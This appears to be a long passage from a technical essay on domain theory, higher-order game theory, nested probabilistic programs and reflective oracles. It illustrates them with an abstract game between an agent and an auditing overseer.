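| 0 | ⊥ only | 1 |
| 1 | ⊥, "yes" and "no" | 3 |
| 2 | The 11 continuous functions from V to V, and the two actions | 13 |
| 3 | The continuous functions from stage 2 to stage 2, and the two actions | More than 43 million |

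An embedding–projection pair connects each stage to the next. For domains D and E, it consists of continuous functions e from D to E and p from E to D, where p(e(x)) = x for every x in D and e(p(y)) ⊑ y for every y in E. Embedding a policy in a richer domain and projecting it back therefore returns the same policy, while projecting first and then embedding may lose information but never adds any. For example, the projection from stage 2 to stage 1 keeps the two actions and sends every rule to ⊥, because stage 1 contains no rules.

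We need both directions because policies are inputs as well as outputs. To apply a stage 2 rule to a stage 2 overseer policy, we first project that policy to stage 1. The rule then returns a stage 1 policy, which we embed in stage 2.

For example, the policy of copying the overseer is ⊥ at stage 1. At stage 2 it is the function that returns "yes" for "yes", "no" for "no" and ⊥ for ⊥. At stage 3 it returns any of the 13 policies of stage 2 unchanged, including the rules. No finite stage contains the complete policy, but the sequence of its versions describes it fully. The bilimit of the stages is the domain of all sequences x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each entry projects to the one before it.

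The bilimit solves the equations for the same reason that Kleene's sequence reaches a fixed point. If we apply the right-hand sides to the whole sequence of stages, we get the same sequence without stage 0, and dropping one stage does not change the bilimit. This works because function spaces and ⊕ preserve bilimits.

The solution can depend on the starting point. The equation D ≅ [D → D] has a trivial solution with one member, and a sequence that starts from one point has only one point at every stage. If we start from two points, ⊥ and a point ⊤ above it, the next stage has three continuous functions. We can embed each point x as the function that always returns x, and project each function f to f(⊥). The bilimit is then a model of the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can be applied to any expression, including itself.

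When two policies meet, each party applies its rule to the other's policy, and they repeat this with the results until both have an action. A copying agent that meets an overseer whose policy is "yes" gets "yes". Two copying policies keep returning copying policies forever, so the outcome is (⊥, ⊥), as in the self-fulfilling case. The bilimit gives every such policy a precise meaning, but it does not supply an action when neither policy can produce one before the other does.

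### Higher-order game theory

Higher-order game theory, which is still being developed, uses function spaces to describe agents that anticipate each other's reasoning to different depths. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The worst outcome is that both go straight.

- A zeroth-order agent makes no prediction. It swerves, because that avoids the worst outcome.
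- A first-order agent predicts the other driver's action and gives the best response. It swerves if the other driver will go straight, and otherwise goes straight.
- A second-order agent predicts that the other driver will respond in this way. It commits to going straight, so the other driver swerves.

Beyond the second order, each driver tries to commit before the other does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Zeroth-order and first-order agents defect. A second-order agent cooperates with probability p if this makes the other player cooperate with probability above p/2. A third-order agent can exploit this by committing to cooperate with 51% of the other player's probability of cooperating.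 The second-order agent then gains 1.02 for every 1 it gives up, so it always cooperates. On average it ends up with 0.02 and the third-order agent with 1.49, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 1.

Commitment also changes the self-defeating case, where the overseer's average payoff at equilibrium is −1. If the overseer could commit to auditing with a probability just above 1/4, the agent's best response would be to take care. The overseer's payoff would then rise to about −1/4, and the agent's would stay at −1.

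To state the theory formally, let A₀ be the set of actions and let ΔX be the space of probability distributions over X. Agents of order n + 1 form the space Aₙ₊₁ = [ΔAₙ → ΔAₙ]. Such an agent takes a belief about which order-n agent it faces and returns a distribution over order-n agents, one of which then plays in its place. Two agents a and b of order n + 1 play as follows:

1. Find distributions c and d over order-n agents such that c = a(d) and d = b(c). This pair is a fixed point, so each agent's belief about the other is correct.
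2. Draw one agent from c and one from d.
3. Repeat both steps with the new agents until only actions remain.

An agent's payoff is an average over the draws. If there are several fixed points, the theory uses the worst one, which gives a lower bound on the payoff. Two first-order agents that always give a best response reach a Nash equilibrium if they can randomise at ties. In Matching Pennies, a player that always chose heads when indifferent would leave the game without a fixed point. But if the player reads its belief one digit at a time, it can never confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2. It keeps reading digits, and something else, such as a tiny error in the belief, has to determine its choice.

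Much of the mathematics is missing. The definition of Δ is not settled, and the existence of suitable fixed points depends on it. Agents of higher order must compute fixed points to work out their payoffs, and it is unknown whether a continuous function can do this. A program cannot always find the exact best probability, so the agents may need to choose good actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. The theory is also meant to include agents of infinite order, which would satisfy A∞ ≅ [ΔA∞ → ΔA∞], but nobody has shown that the bilimit construction provides them. If agents need not be continuous, the orders can continue past infinity, but two agents of the same order may then have no equilibrium.

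### The difficulty with probability

The main obstacle is that the set of distributions whose probabilities add up to 1 has no bottom element, which Kleene's sequence needs as its starting point. In the order that compares distributions entry by entry, no distribution is below a different one, because one probability can rise only if another falls.

Every continuous map from distributions to distributions still has a fixed point, but no rule can choose one that always changes continuously with the map. Suppose a map raises every probability of "yes" by a small amount, up to a maximum of 1. Its only fixed point is 1. If it lowers every probability instead, down to a minimum of 0, its only fixed point is 0. As the map changes gradually from raising to lowering, the fixed point jumps from 1 to 0. When the shift is close enough to zero, a program that knows the map only approximately cannot tell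 which fixed point is correct.

One remedy is to let probabilities add up to less than 1, as with the semimeasures in the previous section. Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin's probabilistic powerdomain (1989) extends this to general domains. Its members, called valuations, assign a probability to each property that a program can confirm in finite time. The zero valuation is the bottom element, so Kleene's theorem applies.

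Another remedy replaces a distribution with a convex set of distributions, ordered by reverse inclusion, so that smaller sets carry more information. The bottom element is the set of all distributions. Abramsky's intervals are the simplest example. To apply a map to a set, we apply it to every member and add any mixtures of the results. If there are finitely many outcomes and the map is continuous, repeating this from the bottom element converges to a least fixed set.

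A third proposal is to choose, among the fixed points, the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A more general version chooses the fixed point closest to a given prior. For three simple programs, the remedies give these chances of "yes":

| Program | Missing probability | Convex sets | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
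| Returns "yes" half the time, otherwise reverses a fresh run | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always reverses a fresh run | At least 0, at most 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Always copies a fresh run | At least 0, at most 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

With two outcomes, the missing-probability and convex-set methods are equivalent. Lower bounds of 5/8 for "yes" and 1/4 for "no" contain the same information as an interval from 5/8 to 3/4 for the probability of "yes". With three or more outcomes, convex sets can represent beliefs that lower bounds cannot, such as the set of all distributions in which two given outcomes are equally likely.

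Convex sets also have the advantage that the least fixed set contains every fixed point of the original map, because each application of the map keeps those points in the set. An agent can therefore rely on anything that holds throughout the set, whichever equilibrium occurs. But the set may be far too large. For the program that always reverses a fresh run, the only consistent probability is 1/2, but the least fixed set contains every probability. The process also never rules out any of its starting probabilities in the self-fulfilling and self-defeating cases.

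Maximum entropy gives a definite distribution when a single fixed point has the greatest entropy, but it cannot select between tied fixed points, such as 0.2 and 0.8 when those are a map's only fixed points. Its selections are also hard to justify. In the self-fulfilling case, it selects the equilibrium in which both parties toss coins, so approval and deference match only half the time. It also conflicts with the least fixed point. For the function on V that returns its input unchanged, the least fixed point is ⊥, but maximum entropy gives "yes", "no" and ⊥ a probability of 1/3 each. As with every other selection rule, the selected fixed point jumps when t passes through zero in the example above.

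### Spaces of beliefs

Belief models in game theory pose a related problem, in which the unknown space contains states of mind instead of policies. The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox limits these models, because a contradiction follows if Ann can hold every belief of the form "Bob assumes p".

Abramsky and Zvesper show that the argument extends to chains of any length, in which one person believes that a second believes, and so on, until the last person assumes something. They also explain that a model can avoid the contradiction if every available operation on truth values is monotone, because each one then has a fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Negation is not monotone on ordinary truth values, so a language without negation avoids the paradox.

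The remaining task is to build a model in which each party can assume every predicate of such a language. Let Sₐ and S_b be the actions open to the agent and the overseer. A party's state consists of an action and a type, which is the set of the other party's states that it regards as possible. The spaces of types must satisfy

Tₐ ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(Sₐ × Tₐ),

where P(X) is a collection of subsets of X. It cannot contain all of them, again by Cantor's theorem.

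The stages begin with a single type for each party. If each party has two actions, a type at the next stage is the set of the other's actions that the party considers possible, so there are 2² = 4 types. A type at the stage after that is a set of pairs, each made up of an action and one of those four types. There are 8 such pairs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 types. The next stage has 2⁵¹² types. To go back a stage, we discard the deepest level of belief.

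These stages lead to a final coalgebra. A coalgebra is a space of states with a map that gives each state a one-level description, here the other party's states that an agent in that state considers possible. A coalgebra is final if every other coalgebra maps into it in exactly one way that preserves these descriptions. Any belief model built from the same actions and the same P therefore has a unique counterpart in the final coalgebra. States and descriptions in a final coalgebra also match one to one, as the equations require.

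Abramsky and Zvesper construct such models in three settings:

- In plain sets, a type may contain only fewer states than some fixed infinite bound. Even if types are finite sets, the construction must continue after infinitely many stages and then go through infinitely many more.
- In Stone spaces, whose points can be told apart by yes-or-no tests, a type is a closed set of states. One infinite sequence of stages is enough. The result closely resembles a model that Brandenburger and Keisler had built by hand.
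- In algebraic lattices, a kind of complete lattice studied in domain theory, P is one of two standard powerdomains. One infinite sequence is again enough.

In all three, the predicates that a party can assume are closed under "and", "or", "some", "every", "believes" and "assumes", though the lattices need an adjustment in some cases. They are not closed under "not". With finite types, this is because the states outside a finite set usually form an infinite set, which no type can hold. The predicate that produces the paradox is a negation, so the model leaves it out.

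Economists had already built similar spaces with probabilities. In the type spaces introduced by John Harsanyi, a type is a probability distribution over the other players' states, and a universal type space contains every consistent hierarchy of such beliefs. Abramsky and Zvesper credit Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet with the first construction for general measurable spaces, and Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo with recasting that construction in terms of final coalgebras.

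Ordinary distributions are hard to use for policies, but they work for type spaces because the unknown space appears only inside what a type describes, never as the input of a function. Projections from later stages to earlier ones are therefore enough, and no distribution has to serve as bottom. However, a universal type space contains only what the parties could believe about each other, and doesn't specify how a policy responds to the other party's policy or which of those beliefs are correct.

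### Programs that reason about each other's reasoning

Probabilistic programs can represent both beliefs and responses. They can make random choices and discard the runs that violate a condition, and a query returns the resulting distribution. A program models reasoning about reasoning when it queries a program that makes its own queries. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, point out that a single Bayesian network cannot represent such inference about inference.

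The standard example is a coordination game from Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (2014), which Zhang and Amin (2022) reuse in *Reasoning about “Reasoning about Reasoning”*. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot communicate. Based on their own preferences alone, Alice would choose café A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. Alice's program draws a café from her own preferences, draws another from her model of Bob, and keeps only the runs in which the two match. Bob's program does the same with a model of Alice. The recursion stops at a depth limit, where Bob just follows his own preferences.

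Alice's own odds for café A are 4 to 1 and Bob's are 9 to 11. Keeping only the matches multiplies these odds together, so each further level of Alice's reasoning multiplies her odds of choosing café A by 36/11. Her chance of choosing it is 0.77 at depth 1, 0.91 at depth 2, 0.97 at depth 3 and 0.9999 at depth 8.

*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) solves a version in which both people have the same preferences over any number of places. At depth n, Alice's chance of choosing a place is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 2n, and Bob's to the power 2n + 1. As n grows, both end up at the most popular place. If two places are equally popular, each person remains equally likely to choose either one at every depth.

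In the first version, certainty about café A and certainty about café B are both fixed points. The depth limit supplies an initial guess that excludes neither café, and the preferences then move the answer towards A. If the combined odds had favoured B, the same procedure would have led to B. As with the random-stopping programs of Cooper and colleagues, what happens at the bottom of the recursion affects the answer.

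Other programs end the recursion with an agent that doesn't reason about the other agents. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) models a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines a runner trying to stay out of sight, and that runner imagines a chaser who heads for a random destination.

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, object that such models treat a future event as if the agent had already observed it. Suppose Alice wants to meet Bob, and each would go to the first of two bars 55% of the time. If the model keeps only the cases where they choose the same bar, Alice has a 60% chance of choosing the first. But if she knows Bob is more likely to be there, she should go there every time.

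The error is more serious if she wants to avoid Bob. Her best plan is to go to the second bar every time, which avoids him 55% of the time. The method of Seaman and colleagues draws a single imagined path for the other agent and conditions on it. According to Tolpin and Dobkin, this would have her choose the second bar with probability 0.55 and expect to avoid Bob every time, when she would actually avoid him only 50.5% of the time. The objection matters less in the café game as the depth grows, because both people's choices approach certainty, but the choices of a pursuer and an evader do not.

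A programming language can rule out some of these mistakes. Chandra and colleagues describe memo, a language with statements such as "thinks" and "chooses" that record which agent holds a belief or makes a choice. "Thinks" statements can be nested to any depth. In one example, Zoe looks for Ali without knowing which bar he is in. A natural but mistaken program in WebPPL, an ordinary probabilistic language, gives them a nearly 100% chance of meeting. The memo compiler rejects the corresponding program, because Zoe's choice depends on a location she does not know.

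### Solving the recursion, and what it means

We can sometimes solve the recursion instead of cutting it off. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) builds a graph of which distributions depend on which others. The graph, which may contain cycles, corresponds to a system of equations that the algorithm solves by fixed-point iteration. In the programming language presented in *Exact Recursive Probabilistic Programming* (2022), the equations are polynomials with no negative coefficients, and a program's meaning is their least solution.

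The three-player programs of Cooper and colleagues show why the solution has to be the least fixed point. Without shared random numbers, each program stops with probability ε and otherwise waits for two new simulations. If z is the chance that a program finishes, then z = ε + (1 − ε)z². One solution is z = 1, which would mean the programs always finish. The other is ε/(1 − ε), which is smaller if ε is below 1/2. For ε = 0.05, iteration from 0 gives 0.05, then 0.0524, and approaches 1/19, or about 5%. This is the true chance, so the programs usually run forever. But exact solutions are not always practical, because inference in this language is intractable in general.

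Nested queries raise a further difficulty. A query divides by the total weight of the runs that satisfy its condition, and this total can differ between runs of the outer program. To define a single step of the outer program, we therefore need the inner program's distribution, which itself depends on how programs take steps.

Zhang and Amin avoid this circularity by giving every computation a budget of steps. The meaning of a program with budget n refers only to meanings with smaller budgets. They prove that as the budget grows, the weight of the runs that have returned a value never falls, and the weight of the runs that have not violated a condition never rises. Both weights therefore have limits, even though the weight of an individual run may keep changing. The result covers programs that may not finish, but it requires that conditions can only reduce a run's weight. Zhang and Amin checked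 the core of their theory with the proof assistant Coq.

Zhang and Amin also prove when two programs are interchangeable. For example, suppose a program tosses a fair coin, draws a second value that is "true" with probability 0.2, and requires the two to match. The requirement reduces the chance that the coin shows "true" from 0.5 to 0.2. If the draw and the requirement are inside a query, the coin stays fair, so the two programs are not interchangeable. A query therefore keeps an agent's reasoning about a fact from changing the fact. In the café game, they show that removing the inner queries doesn't change the result. Jacobs and colleagues likewise reduce the nested normalisations in their version to one.

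If we remove the depth limit from the café game, Alice's program waits for Bob's and Bob's waits for Alice's. No run returns a value within any budget, so the limiting weight of the finished runs is zero. Zhang and Amin's semantics gives this program the meaning of one that never finishes, even though "both go to café A" and "both go to café B" are each consistent predictions.

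## Reflective oracles and randomised answers

In the self-defeating case, the least fixed point leaves both parties waiting, because each probability is exactly at a threshold at the equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues give programs a device that compares probabilities with thresholds and always answers, but may answer at random when the two are equal. No ordinary program can do this, so their theory describes ideal reasoners and does not provide an algorithm. Its main result is that such reasoners play a Nash equilibrium even if each treats the others as ordinary parts of the world.

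### Questions about programs that use the same oracle

An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source of answers, called an oracle. The machines here can also toss coins with any rational probability of heads. A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is an oracle machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. It stands for the question "does M return 1 with probability above p?" The oracle's answer, O(M, p), is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since M may query the same oracle, the correct answer can depend on the oracle's other answers, or even on O(M, p) itself.

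An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) is always 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) is always 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. For example, if M returns 1 with probability 0.7, then O(M, 0.6) is 1, O(M, 0.8) is 0 and O(M, 0.7) can be either. A program can therefore conclude only that the probability is at least p if the answer is 1, and at most p if it is 0.

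Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they repeat the same question. If a repeated question always got the same answer, a player in Matching Pennies could ask the question its opponent uses to choose a side, learn the choice and win every time.

### The liar program

Let L be a program that queries the oracle on whether L returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the oracle's output, 1 − O(L, 1/2). If the oracle outputs 1 with probability x, then L returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

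- If x is below 1/2, L returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, so x = 1, a contradiction.
- If x is above 1/2, L returns 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so x = 0, again a contradiction.

So x = 1/2, and the oracle has to toss a fair coin. L then returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer randomly in a tie like this. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this holds for every reflective oracle. The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about L. For example, O(L, 0.49) is always 1 and O(L, 0.51) is always 0.

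The coin is fair only because L asks about 1/2. If L asked about 0.9 instead, the same argument would make the oracle answer 1 with probability 0.1, and L would return 1 with probability 0.9. The required probability can also be irrational. Suppose a program asks the oracle twice whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and returns 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability (1 − x)². This has to equal 1/2, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

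### Why a reflective oracle exists

A reflective oracle must meet its conditions for infinitely many programs at once, and many of these programs query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by adapting the theorem that Nash used to show that equilibria exist.

A candidate consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The answer list gives, for each M and p, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The forecast list gives, for each M, the probability that M returns 1. The lists may contradict each other, so the proof defines a map f that sends each candidate to a set of acceptable revisions:

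- The revised answer for (M, p) is 1 if the old forecast for M is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the old forecast equals p, any number from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
- The revised forecast for M looks one step ahead and treats M's next state as a new program. If the step is deterministic, the revised forecast for M is the old forecast for that program. If M tosses a coin or calls the oracle, it is an average of the old forecasts for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities or by the old answer list. If M has halted with output 0 or 1, the revised forecast is that output.

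A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own acceptable revisions. Following a program step by step shows that, at a fixed point, the forecast for that program is at least the probability that it returns 1 within any given number of steps, and one minus the forecast is at least the probability that it returns 0 within that number of steps. If the program halts with probability 1, the two bounds meet as the number of steps grows, so the forecast equals the probability that the program returns 1. The rule for answers then gives exactly the two conditions for a reflective oracle.

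Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the sets of acceptable revisions are nonempty and convex and the map has a closed graph. The sets are convex because the acceptable values for each entry are either a single number or the whole interval from 0 to 1. Convexity requires random answers. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 at every tie, both answers would be acceptable but their average, 1/2, would not.

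The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of candidates converges entry by entry and acceptable revisions of them also converge, the limit of the revisions is an acceptable revision of the limit candidate. If the limit forecast for M is above p, the forecasts are eventually all above p, so the revised answers are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1. The case below p is similar, and if the limit forecast equals p, any answer is acceptable. The revised forecasts are averages of earlier numbers, and such averages preserve limits.

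Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, but a candidate has infinitely many entries, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 generalization. Their proof also allows us to fix the answers to some questions in advance, even wrongly, and still find an oracle that meets the conditions for all the others. Unlike Kleene's theorem, Ky Fan's theorem gives no sequence that leads to the fixed point, and it doesn't select one when there are several.

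### The probabilistic reflection principle

The approach has a forerunner in logic. Tarski's undefinability theorem states that a sufficiently expressive and consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence ("this sentence is false"). In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

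The function P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P. According to the reflection principle, if P(φ) is strictly between two rational numbers a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) is strictly between a and b".

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the principle would require P to assign probability 1 to that claim, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would have to assign probability 1 to P(G) being above 1/2, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between any rational bounds on either side of 1/2, such as 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2. P therefore represents its own values to any precision but not exactly, and a reflective oracle has the same limitation at ties.

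*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, reports that Christiano came to a week-long workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to prove consistency. The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it.

The principle is an "outer" one, a statement about P in a richer language. An "inner" version would be stated in P's own language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* explains that P can satisfy the outer principle and assign probability 1 to the claim that it obeys the laws of probability, but must assign probability 0 to the combination of those laws and an inner reflection principle. Reflective oracles avoid this limit by answering questions about the outputs of programs instead of the truth of sentences.

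### An agent that asks which action is better

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. The world is an oracle machine W that returns an outcome, and the agent's program A runs inside it. If the agent is uncertain about the laws of physics or the initial state of the world, W first draws a hypothesis from the agent's probability distribution and then simulates it.

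The agent evaluates an action a by considering a modified world W(a), in which a replaces the output of A and everything else stays the same. In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. A utility function u gives every outcome a rational value from 0 to 1, and the agent should choose the action with the higher expected utility.

It cannot estimate these expectations by running W(0) and W(1) many times. If the world contains another agent of the same kind, each would simulate the other forever. Instead, the agent asks the oracle about a program E, which works as follows:

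1. Run W(1) and W(0) once each and find the utilities u₁ and u₀ of the outcomes.
2. Return 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise return 0.

The difference u₁ − u₀ lies between −1 and 1, so the formula gives a valid probability. Averaged over the world's randomness, E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent's entire program is therefore A = O(E, 1/2). In the example, if $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, then E returns 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

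Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A always chooses an action with maximum expected utility if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for the query (E, 1/2). If the expected utilities are equal, either action is optimal and the oracle may answer at random. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on.

This agent avoids the infinite recursion because it never runs E; it calls the oracle once and halts. Any program that simulates the agent therefore gets a result after that one call, so a world containing many such agents halts if the rest of it does.

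### Several agents play a Nash equilibrium

Now suppose the world contains n agents, each with its own utility function and two actions. Agent i's modified world Wᵢ(a) replaces only that agent's action with a and runs the other agents' actual programs. Agent i's program Eᵢ compares the two actions as before, and Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2). These programs refer to each other's code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. No agent needs a list of the players, because the program that describes its world includes the other agents.

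Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses action 1, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to agent i's question. Because separate calls are independent, agent i faces opponents who choose their actions independently with these probabilities, just as in a game with mixed strategies. There are three possibilities:

- If action 1 has the higher expected utility, Eᵢ returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must answer 1, so sᵢ = 1.
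- If action 0 has the higher expected utility, the oracle must answer 0, so sᵢ = 0.
- If they are equal, sᵢ can be anything.

These are exactly the requirements for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player gives positive probability only to actions that do best against the others' strategies. So every reflective oracle makes the agents play an equilibrium.

Conversely, every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To construct one, we fix the oracle's probabilities of answering 1 to the agents' n questions at the equilibrium probabilities s₁, …, sₙ. The existence proof gives an oracle that keeps these probabilities and meets the conditions for all other queries. In a plain game, the programs E₁, …, Eₙ consult the oracle only about those n questions, so their behaviour depends only on the fixed probabilities. Since these form an equilibrium, the oracle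 meets the conditions for the n questions too.

The self-defeating case shows how the probabilities arise. Rescale the agent's payoffs so that careful behaviour has utility 3/4, unaudited carelessness 1 and audited carelessness 0. For the overseer, an audit has utility 1/2, and skipping the audit has utility 1 if the agent is careful and 0 if it is careless. Let action 1 be carelessness for the agent and an audit for the overseer. The two comparison programs then return 1 with these probabilities:

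| Comparison program | Against action 1 by the other party | Against action 0 by the other party | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's: is carelessness better? | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 − a/2 |
| Overseer's: is an audit better? | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 + c/2 |

As before, a is the chance of an audit and c is the chance of carelessness. The agent's question is a tie if a = 1/4, and the overseer's is a tie if c = 1/2. Any other pair of values leads to the same contradictions as in the original game.

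The oracle therefore answers 1 to the overseer's question a quarter of the time and to the agent's question half the time. The overseer's question is a tie, which alone would allow any value of a, but the agent's question is also a tie only when a is 1/4. Neither party's program tosses a coin to choose its action, so all the randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle.

The grounded case needs no randomness, because the log determines the answers to both parties' questions. The self-fulfilling case has several consistent answers, each from a different reflective oracle.

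Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result with James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's justification of mixed strategies. An action is ratifiable if it is still the best choice after the agent takes into account the evidence that it is choosing that action. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies must avoid matching an accurate predictor. Choosing heads is evidence that the predictor will also play heads, so the player would then prefer tails. Tossing a fair coin, however, is ratifiable. Reflective oracles impose a similar requirement on all the players at once.

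The result strongly supports treating players as ordinary parts of the world. Classical game theory assumes that players can randomise and that each strategy is a best response to the others. Here, both follow when agents maximise expected utility and share a reflective oracle.

### Programs that may not halt

The two conditions apply only to programs that halt with probability 1, and a program cannot always check whether another one does. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore also prove that there are oracles with a stronger property, which covers programs that may run forever. The condition for answering 1 is unchanged, but the oracle must now answer 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. If M halts with probability 1, this is equivalent to the original condition for answering 0.

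Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Between these values, Leike and colleagues allow either answer, or a random choice between them.

A stricter definition, as given in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), requires every program M to have a single crossover point q. This number is at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most one minus the probability that M returns 0. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.5 to 0.8.

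The oracle thereby completes the program's semimeasure to an ordinary probability distribution, with probability q for output 1 and 1 − q for output 0. If M halts with probability 1, the lower and upper limits are equal and the completion changes nothing. If M never halts, q can be anything from 0 to 1. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the stricter definition to programs with any finite number of possible outputs. They also note that the oracle may complete two programs differently even if they have the same output probabilities.

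A program can find q by binary search. It tests whether q is above 1/2, then tests 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the remaining interval each time. If a threshold equals q, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still converges to q, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. For example, if q is 1/2, the search may continue in either half, but every later answer moves it towards 1/2.

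Binary search can also produce a random output with exactly the completed probabilities, even though no finite number of questions reveals q exactly. After each answer, the program tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the program returns the oracle's latest answer; otherwise it continues searching the remaining interval. It asks two questions on average. If q is 0.7, it returns 1 with probability 0.7.

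In domain theory, a program that always runs a fresh copy of itself and reverses the output never halts. A reflective oracle completes a program's output distribution by assigning any probability of not halting to the outputs 0 and 1, consistently with every program that uses the oracle. A program can then sample from its own completed distribution and reverse the result. This program halts with probability 1, so its probability q of returning 1 satisfies q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/2. Completion makes reflective oracles suitable for priors over all programs, which *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) develops.

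### The converse Lawvere problem

Lawvere's lemma shows that no collection of programs can represent every yes-or-no predicate on itself, because negation has no fixed point. If the answers are probabilities instead, the lemma no longer leads to an immediate contradiction, because every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) asked whether such a collection exists for probabilities. The problem is to find a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. We can think of the points of X as agents, each taking some action with a probability that depends on which agent it observes. Every continuous rule for responding to agents would then belong to some agent in X. This became known as the converse Lawvere problem, because it starts from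 a set of values with the fixed-point property and looks for the collection X that Lawvere assumed.

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) answers the question "in spirit" by replacing continuous functions with functions that oracle machines can realise. A machine realises a function g from numbers to probabilities if, for every n, it halts on input n with probability 1 and returns 1 with probability g(n). With the oracle machines numbered, f(i, n) is the completed probability that machine i returns 1 on input n.

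Eisenstat shows that every such g appears in the list, so some i has f(i, n) = g(n) for every n. The output probabilities of the machine that realises g already add up to 1, and completion never lowers either of them, so completing the machine leaves them unchanged. An oracle machine can also realise f itself.

Ordinary computation has no counterpart to this. By the diagonal argument, no computable function that is defined for all inputs can have every such function among its rows. A list of all Turing machines avoids the contradiction only because some machines never halt. With a reflective oracle, f always has a value, and diagonalising reproduces the liar program instead of a contradiction. An oracle machine can realise 1 − f(n, n), so this function is row i for some i. Then f(i, i) = 1 − f(i, i), so f(i, i) = 1/2.

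The function that returns 1 when f(n, n) is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise would still cause a contradiction if an oracle machine could compute it, because it would have to differ from itself at that machine's number. No oracle machine can compute it, since a machine that queries the oracle about whether f(n, n) is above 1/2 may get a random answer when the value is exactly 1/2. So reflective oracles, like domain theory, restrict the admissible operations.

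Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. The argument is circular, as Eisenstat acknowledges, because the existence proof for reflective oracles relies on Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. A commenter on the post asks why the result isn't called the universal-machine property, a standard notion in the theory of computation, and Eisenstat agrees that it is that property.

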